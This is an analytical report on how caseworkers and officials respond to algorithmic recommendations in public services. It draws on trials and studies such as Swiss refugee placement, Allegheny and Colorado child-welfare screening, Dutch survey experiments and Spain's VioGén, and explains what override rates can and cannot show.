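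Participants were right 76 per cent of the time without help, and the image-recognition model was right 84.8 per cent of the time on its own. At every competitive cut-off, the strict version, which limited participants to the options in the set, led to more correct answers than the lenient one, which let them choose outside it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) offers the explanation that, with the lenient version, participants found the right answer outside the set less often than they answered wrongly when the set contained it. Some of those wrong answers may have come from within the set, which a strict system would also allow, but the strict version's better results suggest that people often left the set when they should have stayed in it.

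This is a serious argument against easy overrides, but the task was very different from casework. Every photograph had one right answer, and the participants were not specialists. They also had no information about the picture that was unavailable to the model, whereas a caseworker has often met the client. There is some evidence from professionals. Straitouri and colleagues cite a study in which doctors and nurses used a Google tool that gave them a set of possible skin conditions, and improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases.

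Casework also differs from a photograph quiz because one decision often affects the next. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of such linked decisions, in which 1,600 participants played a game about controlling wildfires. An AI agent narrowed the actions open to the player, and a separate algorithm adjusted how far the narrowing went. Players with narrowed choices did about 30 per cent better than those who played alone, but only just over 2 per cent better than the AI agent did by itself. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from letting the AI agent play alone.

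### Swiss refugee placement

The best field evidence comes from Switzerland, where the State Secretariat for Migration assigns refugees to one of the 26 cantons, or states. Some refugees must go to a particular canton because of close family or medical needs. Officials may send the others to any canton that has not filled its quota. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an algorithm could improve that choice.

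The algorithm, GeoMatch, predicted how much of the next three years each adult would spend employed in each canton. It used age, gender, nationality, native language and a few other facts from the official register, which did not record education or work experience. It then recommended a canton to raise total employment within the quotas.

Between January 2020 and June 2023, a computer randomly gave each eligible case either a GeoMatch recommendation or a canton drawn at random from those with room. The two groups had separate but identical quotas, so GeoMatch could not succeed simply by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs. Officers saw one recommended canton, in the same format for both groups, and did not know how the computer had chosen it. They could still place the refugees elsewhere.

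The main analysis covers 2,000 cases, each a single refugee or a family. Adults in the control group worked for 22.3 per cent of their first three years. The figure was 2.2 percentage points higher in the GeoMatch group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 4.33 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. The gain is modest, at roughly three weeks of extra work per adult over three years, but the tool costs little to run. The gain also seems to grow with time. Three years after placement, the share of cases with at least one adult in work was 5.2 points higher in the GeoMatch group.

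The gain differed greatly between years. Among refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, it was 3.9 points, with an interval from 1.11 to 6.68. Among those placed in 2020 and 2021, the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. They attribute this to the pandemic. GeoMatch was trained on data from refugees who looked for work before the pandemic, while the early cohorts were looking for jobs in restaurants and hotels that were closed or short of customers. If the researchers are right, this is an example of new cases no longer resembling past ones.

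The explanation is plausible, and the researchers warned of the problem in the analysis plan they registered before receiving the employment data. But the plan did not specify a comparison between cohorts, and the statistical evidence for a difference between the two periods is only moderate. The 3.9-point figure therefore deserves less confidence than the 2.2-point one. Several of the researchers also helped develop GeoMatch, which makes it more important that they registered their plan in advance.

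Officers were legally free to choose another canton, but they followed 96.5 per cent of GeoMatch's recommendations and 97.3 per cent of the random ones. Many of the exceptions involved family ties or medical needs that required a particular canton.

The random draws were meant to resemble the agency's ordinary procedure, in which officials work from records and do not meet the refugees. GeoMatch therefore did better than something close to a lottery, but the trial does not show whether it would have done better than an officer who interviewed each refugee and thought hard about where to send them. The result is still important because governments make many decisions in which officials have several lawful options and little information for choosing between them, and a modest prediction can help with such decisions.

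### Forecasts that caseworkers ignored

A 2005 Swiss trial by Behncke and colleagues gave forecasts to officials who knew their clients. The researchers randomly chose which caseworkers in 21 employment offices would have access to the forecasts. A website showed these caseworkers how many months of stable work each jobseeker could expect in the coming year after each type of programme. In one example, the forecast was 6.7 months with no programme for the time being, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a course on job search.

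The website also marked the statistically best options in green and the worst in red. The green options resembled a prediction set, although the researchers used a different method to build the list. Caseworkers could choose any programme and received no reward for following the advice.

Caseworkers looked at the forecasts for only 37 per cent of their jobseekers, and 21 of the 142 never looked at any. These figures mostly exclude Geneva, because caseworkers there hardly used the system. Caseworkers with access to the forecasts chose the top-rated option for 12 per cent of jobseekers and an option from the green list for 29 per cent. Colleagues without access chose these options exactly as often. The trial could not show whether the forecasts were useful, because caseworkers did not act on them.

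Behncke and colleagues conclude that full discretion is unlikely to work with such a system, at least in a pilot, and suggest paying caseworkers a bonus for complying. They suspect that caseworkers were too confident in their own experience or feared for their future autonomy. Both are possible, but some caseworkers may have had good reason to discount the forecast, since it covered only the next twelve months and they wanted their clients to find lasting jobs.

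The two trials differed in ways that could explain much of the gap in take-up. The migration officers received one recommendation inside the tool they used for placements, and had to send the refugee somewhere. The job centre caseworkers had to open a separate website, saw their clients about once a month, and could decide to do nothing for the moment.

### When the law allows several answers

The benefit test counts how often caseworkers find the right answer, so each case must have one. Labelling a photograph of a chair has a right answer. The Swiss migration agency had no right answers to check against, but it could compare cantons once it decided to measure success in months of work. Many discretionary decisions have no such measure. If a claimant misses an appointment, the law may allow either a warning or a cut of a quarter in benefits, and an official who gives the warning has not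 made an error. To calculate coverage, a benefits agency would first have to declare one of the two correct, and so make the choice that the legislature left to the caseworker.

Agencies will be tempted to avoid this problem by treating past decisions as the right answers. A coverage of 95 per cent then means only that the list usually contains what earlier caseworkers did. Suppose Finland's Kela had built a prediction set from its decisions to make flat-rate cuts to social assistance. Because officials had stopped making the smaller cuts that the law allowed, the set would have left those cuts out and still had a coverage close to 100 per cent.

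Past decisions are an especially poor guide to unusual cases. An option the law provides for exceptional hardship will appear in few old files, so a model will tend to give it a low score even when the hardship is real. Even at a low miss rate, such as 5 per cent, the misses may fall mainly on the people for whom the legislature created the discretion. A good average result also does not fulfil an official's duty to consider the individual case.

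The test also treats every mistake as equally bad, a limitation that Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge in their measure of harm. A claimant who wrongly loses the whole payment may be unable to pay the rent, while one who gets an unnecessary warning loses very little. An agency could give the worse mistakes more weight, but choosing the weights is a policy decision that can't be settled by data.

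Even if past decisions were sound, the law may change. The Finnish ceilings on cuts, for example, applied only until February 2026. A cut-off based on decisions from 2025 would have lost its guarantee when the rules changed. The agency would then have had to show caseworkers every option the new law allowed until it had enough decisions under the new rules to calculate another cut-off.

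## How caseworkers respond to a recommendation

Even a tool that shows every lawful option may recommend one of them. Suppose a claimant missed an appointment, and the file contains a hospital letter dated that day. The tool recommends cutting the payment by half, and the caseworker accepts the recommendation, although she could choose any of the four other lawful responses.

The caseworker may have accepted the recommendation for several reasons. She may have trusted the tool and never opened the claimant's letter. She may have read it and treated a cut of half as a sensible starting point. She may think claimants like this one always have an excuse. Or she may have disagreed with the tool but had forty cases left and did not want to explain herself to a supervisor. The agency needs to know which reason applied, because a course on the limits of algorithms might help a caseworker who trusts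 the tool too much but would do little for one who is short of time.

### Telling the responses apart

A caseworker who leaves a letter about a case unopened because the tool has already given an answer shows automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides this bias into errors of omission, in which an official misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which she acts on a wrong recommendation without considering the evidence against it. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, ignoring a tool after seeing it make mistakes, sometimes even when it is more accurate than the people who use it.

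Anchoring means that caseworkers' judgements shift towards the first figure they see. Selective adherence means that they follow advice more readily when it fits what they already believe, including stereotypes. Deference here means that they follow advice they think is wrong, because disagreeing would take too long or invite blame.

All of these can end in the same click, so a researcher has to change something about the case or the advice to tell them apart:

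| Response | What to change or measure | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Say that the advice comes from a machine or from a colleague, and log which documents officials open | Officials follow the machine more often, or leave the letter unopened once it has given an answer |
| Anchoring | Recommend a quarter or a half at random | Officials who saw the higher figure make larger cuts, even if they reject the advice |
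| Selective adherence | Change only the claimant's name | Officials follow the same harsh advice more often for one group |
| Distrust of the machine | Let officials see the tool make a mistake | They follow it less than before, or less than equally good advice from a colleague |
| Deference | Ask for a private opinion as well as a signed decision, then make disagreeing easier | The two answers differ, and the difference shrinks when disagreeing costs less |

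Anchoring is easy to miss because it can affect even a caseworker who overrides the tool. A caseworker who would have given only a warning may see a recommendation to cut the payment by half, decide that this is too harsh, and cut it by a quarter. The agency will count her decision as independent, although she would not have cut the payment without the recommendation.

An office's average acceptance rate can also hide opposite faults. If half the staff accept every recommendation and the other half reject every one, the office follows 50 per cent of them, which could look like careful judgement.

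### Three experiments with a fictional school board

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three survey experiments in the Netherlands. They based the task on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who had a good record but lost her job because of an algorithm's score.

Participants acted as high school board members who had to choose which one of three teachers, all hired for a trial period, would not have their contract renewed. Ordinary citizens can sit on Dutch school boards, so the first two experiments used members of the public.

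Participants saw a short written assessment of each teacher by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well the teacher would perform. The researchers told a random half of the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that consultants had. Both groups read that the predictions were 95 per cent accurate.

The score and the written assessment always conflicted. The three teachers scored 4, 6 and 8, and the one who scored 4 never had the worst written assessment. A participant who dismissed her therefore followed the score against other evidence. Few participants did so:

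| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no automation bias, meaning that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same score against the same contrary evidence. About one citizen in nine still followed the algorithm. Under a looser definition, some of them did show automation bias, though they may have been just as willing to defer to a human expert.

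The two citizen samples together were large enough to detect a difference of roughly five percentage points, so a smaller preference for the machine could have gone unnoticed.

The experiment also does not show that the people who rejected the score decided well, because it had no correct answer and measured only whose advice people took. A score that really was 95 per cent accurate might deserve more weight than a few lines from a human resources officer.

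The second experiment also tested for stereotypes. The teacher who scored 4 had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, for about half of the participants and a typical Dutch surname for the rest. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6 per cent when she had the Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret this as selective adherence.

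The evidence for that reading is fairly weak. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which tests for an effect only in the predicted direction. The researchers had registered that prediction in advance, which makes the test defensible, but the usual two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.083. When they excluded participants who had not read the task properly, the difference shrank to 9.5 versus 7 per cent and was no longer significant.

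The researchers had also expected an algorithm to make selective adherence worse, because its apparent neutrality could give people an excuse to act on a prejudice. Instead, participants dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name twice as often when the scores came from consultants (12.9 against 6.2 per cent), but dismissed the two almost equally often when the scores came from an algorithm (11.6 against 10.6 per cent). The difference between these two gaps could be due to chance, so the study is not good evidence that algorithms either worsen or cure the problem.

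### Why the civil servants answered differently

In the third experiment the pattern reversed, and civil servants dismissed the low-scoring teacher less often when she had the Moroccan name (5.0 against 8.3 per cent). They were also less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants, which suggests that they distrusted the algorithm.

The survey's timing probably matters, because it began on 2 February 2021, shortly after the Dutch government resigned in mid-January over a childcare benefit scandal. The Dutch tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to flag benefit applications as high-risk, and nationality was one of its criteria. Officials checked the flagged applications by hand, but wrongly accused many families of fraud, a large share of them with dual nationality. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal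 when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider three explanations for the lack of selective adherence. Professional training may help civil servants resist prejudice, but the researchers doubt this because other studies have found discrimination by trained officials. Participants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially as a panel with links to the government ran the survey. The researchers prefer the third explanation, that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

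Some evidence suggests that the scandal caused the distrust of algorithms. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results on stereotypes are harder to interpret, because the scandal would have strengthened both sincere concern about discrimination and the wish to appear fair in a survey.

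Studies of real cases avoid part of this problem because the decision-makers are not answering a survey about a fictional person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a study by Stevenson of judges in the US state of Kentucky, which made risk scores mandatory in pretrial decisions in 2011. Judges were more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one, though they may have been responding to things they knew about the defendants that the researcher did not.

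### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what officials do when a real tool is wrong. Screeners at the county's hotline for child abuse and neglect decide which reports the county should investigate. The law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse, but leaves most reports of neglect to the screener's judgment.

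In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For each report, the tool used records from the child welfare system, the courts, the jail and other services to estimate how likely the children were to be removed from home or reported again, and gave the report a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a screener could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

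Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners saw incorrect scores for some families. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but a few were far off. The analysis covers 11,802 reports in which screeners had a real choice, from 2015 to 2017, before and after the tool was introduced.

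Screeners did use the tool. Before it existed, the county investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards, it investigated 71 per cent of such cases. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the county had a limited number of investigators. It therefore investigated more of the highest-scoring cases and fewer of the lower-scoring ones.

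But screeners also used their own judgment. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they referred almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest, for investigation. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, against 15 per cent of the others they visited. The screeners had evidently identified many families in which the investigators also saw a serious problem.

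Screeners were less good at correcting scores that were too high. They chose to investigate in 66 per cent of cases with the mandatory label, and this fell only to 57 per cent when the label was a mistake. At lower scores, they treated families whose scores were too high much like families with correct scores. They were therefore better at avoiding errors of omission than errors of commission. This may be safer for children, but some families will have been investigated because of a database error.

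Screeners may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. They knew what the caller had said and could open many of the records the tool used. A screener who forms her own view from that information will tend to choose higher-risk families whatever score the tool displays. The children benefit as much as if she had noticed the error, but this depends on her having the information and the time to use it.

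De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also helped that the screeners had learned the job before the tool was introduced. They are less sure whether it helped that the tool didn't explain its scores. With a list of the facts behind each score, screeners might have noticed the fault, or they might have decided they didn't need to look at the original records.

### Race and the Allegheny tool

Later findings on whether the tool or the screeners did more to reduce racial disparities in Allegheny seem contradictory at first. A 2022 paper concluded that screeners had reduced the disparities in the tool's recommendations. The county then sent the researchers a corrected dataset, and they repeated the analysis. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) report that the tool alone would have selected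 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children for investigation, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners using the tool selected 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, a gap of 7.1 points.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tool because the hypothetical rule selected every child the tool rated as high-risk. That was 58 per cent of all the children, more than the screeners chose. Allegheny never intended to rely on the tool alone, but a county that did would have had to raise the cut-off to match its number of investigators, and the racial gap could have been different at the higher cut-off.

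The corrected data also reversed one of the original results. The first analysis found the tool alone more accurate than the screeners who used it (51.0 to 46.5 per cent), but the second found the screeners more accurate (50.4 to 48.4 per cent). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also question the comparison itself, because the tool predicts a child's long-term outcomes, which screeners are not trying to predict.

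*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, July 2026) instead compares screeners' decisions before and after they had the tool, using almost 80,000 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to choose an investigation if a report involved a Black child. The tool narrowed that gap by about 3 points. It also narrowed the racial gap in removals from home within three months by 1.7 points, or nearly half.

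The two findings are compatible. Screeners with the tool produced a smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone, and a smaller gap than screeners produced without it. Even the corrected figures from Stapleton and colleagues weakly support the second comparison, since the gap was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 afterwards.

The improvement came mainly from the reports with the highest scores, where an investigation was the default and screeners needed approval to close the report. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations in this group rose for both races, but slightly more for white children. The default may have worked by making screeners investigate high-risk white families they would previously have passed over. If so, narrowing the screeners' discretion reduced unequal treatment.

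Rittenhouse and colleagues have a stake in the result because two of the three helped develop the tool. They also assume that nothing else changed the racial gap in screening when the tool was introduced. They found that the rates for Black and white children had followed similar trends before 2016, which makes the assumption more believable but cannot rule out another change that coincided with the tool.

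### A score that helped without being followed

A randomized trial in Colorado gives stronger evidence because it randomized which families had a score. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports on a county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. As in Allegheny, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Unlike in Allegheny, a high score did not trigger a default decision, and teams could ignore the tool altogether.

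The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. The screen showed scores only for a randomly selected group of households. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Teams recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see one.

The teams with scores investigated the same share of reports as those without, and did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. But the children in the score group had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. Someone who looked only at whether staff followed the tool might have missed this effect.

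That figure warrants some caution because its p-value is 0.068. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about seven times in a hundred. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, with a p-value of 0.046. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. All six moved in the right direction, so a real benefit seems more likely than not, but a second trial would be valuable.

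The score could help teams even when they did not follow it. The tool summarised the family's history but did not take the new allegation into account. A child with a long history could score 20 even if the latest report described nothing that the law counts as abuse, while a child with no history could score 1 despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together the past and let them concentrate on what had changed. A larger share of investigations then went to children who later proved to be in danger.

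A team that anchored on the score could easily have misjudged the risk, because the chance of foster care did not rise in proportion to the score. It was 14 per cent at a score of 15 and 48 per cent at a score of 20. The screen showed these probabilities, but the teams seem to have discussed only the scores. Even so, there is little sign that high scores made them more likely to investigate. This may be because they heard the full allegation before anyone looked up the score, so they already had a view of the case.

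The trial also found that teams without the tool investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and that this gap almost disappeared when teams saw the score. This result agrees with the later findings from Allegheny but adds little support to them, because the sample included only 170 Black children and some of the groups compared had little more than 20.

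The investigation rate for the highest-risk group rose by 13 percentage points in Allegheny, where closing such a report required a supervisor's approval, and hardly changed in the Colorado county, where no approval was required. The approval rule could explain much of this difference, but the counties differed in other ways too. Colorado's teams decided together, for example, while Allegheny's screeners made individual recommendations. Neither study compared staff's private judgments with the decisions they signed, so the contrast is only indirect evidence of deference.

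### Why experiments and offices give different results

In the Dutch experiments nine out of ten people rejected the score, while in Allegheny the tool changed which families the county investigated. The simplest explanation is that the Dutch participants could not miss the contrary evidence, which appeared in a small table next to the score. Much of the automation bias that researchers have found among pilots is a failure to look for such evidence. The caseworker with the hospital letter has to open it herself, and an experiment that puts the letter in front of her cannot test whether she would have opened it.

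Participants in the experiments could also disagree without getting approval or giving a reason. In an office, disagreeing may require a supervisor's signature or, as with the Home Office's IPIC tool, a written reason. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on automated advice, while having to answer to others reduced it. Accountability may not have this effect in casework if officials have to justify only their disagreements.

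The Dutch participants used an unfamiliar tool once, whereas pilots and doctors use some devices for years and find them nearly always right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that officials will defer more as they gain experience with tools that perform well. But deference can also decline over time. In the Kentucky study, judges released more defendants just after the scores became mandatory, but most of that increase disappeared within a few years. An evaluation in a tool's first month may therefore not predict how officials will respond to it in its fifth year.

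Caseworkers' responses also depend on whether the tool is establishing a fact or making a prediction. Studies of automation bias mostly involve diagnosis, such as determining whether an engine has failed. Studies of algorithm aversion mostly involve predictions about people, which are often wrong whoever makes them, and users soon see the mistakes. Caseworkers deal with both kinds of question. A caseworker may accept without checking a tool's finding that a certificate is missing, but dismiss its forecast that the claimant will miss the next appointment.

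Experiments are the weaker evidence on stereotypes, because participants who know that researchers are watching may hide their prejudices. Real decisions show what officials do when a person's income or safety is at stake, but they rarely show why.

All of these tools produced a score or a label, which an official who disagrees can ignore. A drafted decision letter could have a stronger effect, because an official who disagrees with it has to rewrite it. An agency that plans to have generative AI write its refusals therefore cannot take reassurance from the Dutch and American results.

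### Inputs, case notes and skill

Staff also adapt to a tool over months and years, often in ways that its decision records don't show. A caseworker who cannot easily change the tool's output may change the information she enters. Suppose the tool classifies every absence without a medical certificate as unexcused. A claimant's clinic confirms by telephone that he was there, but the form has no box for a telephone call, so the caseworker ticks "certificate received". The tool then recommends no action, and she accepts the recommendation.

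The claimant gets a fair result, but the file contains a false statement and shows the caseworker agreeing with the tool, so the agency will not learn that the form needs another box. If the agency later trains a model on these files, the training data will include certificates that never existed. A caseworker can use the same method to get a harsher outcome than the facts support.

Zouridis and colleagues described this kind of hidden influence in Dutch agencies. The opportunity for it depends on where a tool gets its data. An official who types in the answers herself can influence the result much more than a screener in Allegheny, who could do little to change a score that came from county databases.

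Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, draw on two years of observation at a US child-welfare agency where caseworkers collected information about families and entered it into several algorithms. When the tools worked badly, caseworkers had to restore the procedures and decisions the tools had disrupted, which the researchers call repair work. They did this on top of their other duties and under the same time limits, so an agency that counts only the time a tool saves will overlook the extra work.

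Saxena and Guha also summarise interviews that Kawakami and colleagues held with Allegheny's screeners. The screeners had received little information about how the tool worked and thought it unreliable because its scores sometimes surprised them. They made a shared game of learning how it behaved. This was a sensible way to find out when the tool deserved attention, even if it looks like distrust. The county could have made it unnecessary by explaining the tool.

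Case notes may change as well. In *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2022) used software to analyse notes from an agency in the American Midwest that serves about 900 families. The agency trains its caseworkers to write detailed narratives because colleagues, the parents' lawyers, the district attorney's office and the judge all rely on them. Under its guidelines, notes on a family visit should cover how the visit went, what concerns arose and how the parents responded. The analysis revealed work that earlier researchers had missed when they observed the agency's staff.

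Saxena and colleagues suggest that such notes could be a better basis for decision support than the administrative data that most risk tools use. That may be true of the notes now, while caseworkers write them for other people. Once a tool uses the notes, a caseworker has a reason to consider how they will affect its output. She might leave out that a father seemed tense during a visit, because a colleague would understand the remark but a model might raise the family's risk score. The notes would then lose some of the detail that made them useful. This is a prediction, not a finding of their study. An agency could test it by comparing notes written before and after a tool begins to use them.

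Loss of skill is harder to observe because it may not show while the tool works. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired after the tool arrived would have coped as well with the wrong scores. The experienced screeners knew how to read the raw records because they had once had to rely on them. A newcomer who always has a score may get much less practice.

Caseworkers may not gain skill from practice if they never learn how their cases turned out. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that even before the tool, Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had assessed. The caseworkers in Swiss job centres had the same problem. An agency that wants to preserve its staff's judgement would have to tell them about outcomes as well as let them decide some cases unaided.

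An agency could measure the loss by hiding the score in a random sample of cases, as the Colorado trial did, and comparing staff who joined before the tool with staff who joined after it. The earlier recruits would also have more experience of the job, which would complicate the comparison. The agency could reduce that problem by testing each group after the same number of years in the job, provided it began testing before introducing the tool.

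## Telling a real human decision from a nominal one

Caseworkers sign decisions in their own names, even if they have never worked without an algorithmic score. A decision is nominal if the caseworker would have signed the opposite one just as readily had the tool recommended it. Real and nominal decisions look the same in the case file, so to tell them apart, an agency has to look at its caseworkers' working conditions and then test whether they catch the tool's mistakes.

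### What a caseworker needs in order to decide

Governments often require human involvement without explaining what it consists of. Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of public algorithms. Seven called for "meaningful" involvement, but none defined it precisely. Their main criteria were that officials can disagree with the tool, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. In an office, this requires authority to depart from the tool's output, access to the full file, enough time, competence, and no penalty for departing from the output.

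On paper, most officials have the authority to decide, but their superiors can take it away without changing a rule. In June 2017, the US immigration agency ICE stopped its detention tool from recommending release, though officers could still release people. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, the tool then recommended detention much more often, but officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided on release, so an officer's decision to release someone was really a proposal.

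The caseworker whose claimant was in hospital can consider his letter only if it is in the file she sees and she has time to open it. An agency can check in an afternoon whether its caseworkers have enough time, by comparing how long it takes to read a file properly with the time the caseload allows. If a proper reading takes 20 minutes and the caseload allows 6 minutes per case, she could read only three files in ten, even if she spent no time on the others. She must then sign at least 70 per cent of her decisions without having read the file properly, whatever her instructions are.

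A competent caseworker knows the law, the subject and what the tool leaves out. Agencies often try to show caseworkers what it leaves out by putting an explanation next to the output, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even incorrect ones. A plain list of what the tool ignores may be more useful. For example, the Colorado child-welfare score covered only a family's history, so the teams had to judge the new allegation themselves.

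The penalty for departing from a tool's recommendation is often informal. In *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, Martínez Cristóbal (2026) argues that a Spanish official who contradicts a risk tool has to justify herself to her superiors and takes the blame alone if somebody is later hurt. If she follows the tool and it is wrong, the harm counts as a fault of the protocol. He bases this argument on documents and theory and did not measure how officials behave.

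Research on American bail judges gives his argument some support. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright finds this consistent with judges having less to fear from a mistake when they can point to the recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and went back to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges had no better reason to trust the tool in those weeks, but an unpopular release would have done more harm to their chances of re-election.

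### What an override rate can show

An office can meet all five conditions and still have staff who accept everything, so the agency also needs to measure what they do. Most agencies that measure anything count overrides. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Caseworkers correct 30 of the wrong ones, but they also overturn 18 of the 900 right ones:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
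|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker accepts | 882 | 70 | 952 |
| Caseworker overrides | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Caseworkers overrode 48 of the tool's 1,000 outputs, a rate of 4.8 per cent. They corrected 30 of its 100 errors (30 per cent) and wrongly reversed 18 of its 900 correct outputs (2 per cent), which left 88 errors. The last two percentages are a much better guide to the quality of the review than the override rate, which combines good and bad overrides. The same number of overrides would have left 52 errors if all had been right, 148 if all had been wrong, and about 138 if caseworkers had picked the outputs at random.

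An outsider who knows only the tool's error rate and the override rate can still work out the fewest errors that could remain. Let e be the tool's error rate, v the override rate, c the share of all outputs that caseworkers correct and w the share that they wrongly overturn. The error rate after review, r, is then:

r = e − c + w

Every correction is an override, so c cannot be larger than v. And w cannot be less than zero. Therefore:

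r ≥ e − v

In the example, at least 10 − 4.8 = 5.2 per cent of the decisions must be wrong, and the true figure is 8.8 per cent. The gap of 3.6 points is twice the share of wrong overrides, because each wrong override adds an error and uses up an override that could have removed one. If the law allows more than two outcomes, a caseworker may also replace one wrong outcome with another, which widens the gap but doesn't affect the bound.

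The bound is useful when a tool is often wrong and caseworkers rarely override it. If 20 per cent of outputs are wrong and caseworkers override 5 per cent of all outputs, at least 15 per cent of final decisions are wrong, however well caseworkers choose which outputs to override.

A low override rate does not show whether caseworkers are really deciding unless the error rate is also known. If only 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, careful caseworkers should override about 1 per cent of all outputs. But staff may also accept nearly everything because they have no basis for disagreeing. The Swiss migration officers accepted 97.3 per cent of the cantons that a computer had drawn at random, so their agreement was no evidence that a recommendation was good.

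Overrides can also do harm when they are rare. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, show that overseers who may change only a limited share of recommendations can still undermine the policy the tool was meant to carry out. Suppose a job centre's tool recommends 100 of 1,000 people for training, and includes 50 carers among them because the government wants to help carers into work. Caseworkers could refuse training to all 50 carers with an override rate of only 5 per cent.

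If managers set a target for overrides, staff could meet it by overturning correct outputs. This would make the office's decisions worse while making it look more independent.

Somebody also has to decide which outputs are wrong, which is difficult when the law allows several outcomes. An agency could count an output as wrong if it is unlawful, is based on a factual error or does not account for something the official had to consider.

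### Override rates in Spain and elsewhere

VioGén, a tool overseen by Spain's interior ministry, estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. The police choose protection measures according to the risk level, from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button. Officers can raise the level by hand, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which they kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases. Spanish officials still put the figure at about 95 per cent ten years later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report.

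In *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, the research group Eticas concludes from the same percentage that the decision is being left to an algorithm. This may be true, but the percentage doesn't establish it without VioGén's error rate, which the figures in The Star's report do not provide. About 8 per cent of the women VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those it rated at low risk reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had been at one of these two levels.

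These numbers are alarming, but a woman rated "low" risk who is attacked did not necessarily have the wrong score, because a low risk is still a risk. Judging the scores' accuracy would require the ministry to state how much risk each level is supposed to cover. The 98 killings don't give an error rate either, because the review leaves out women who had the same scores and were not harmed. And if the police guard a woman because of her high score, they may prevent an attack, which makes a correct score look like a false alarm.

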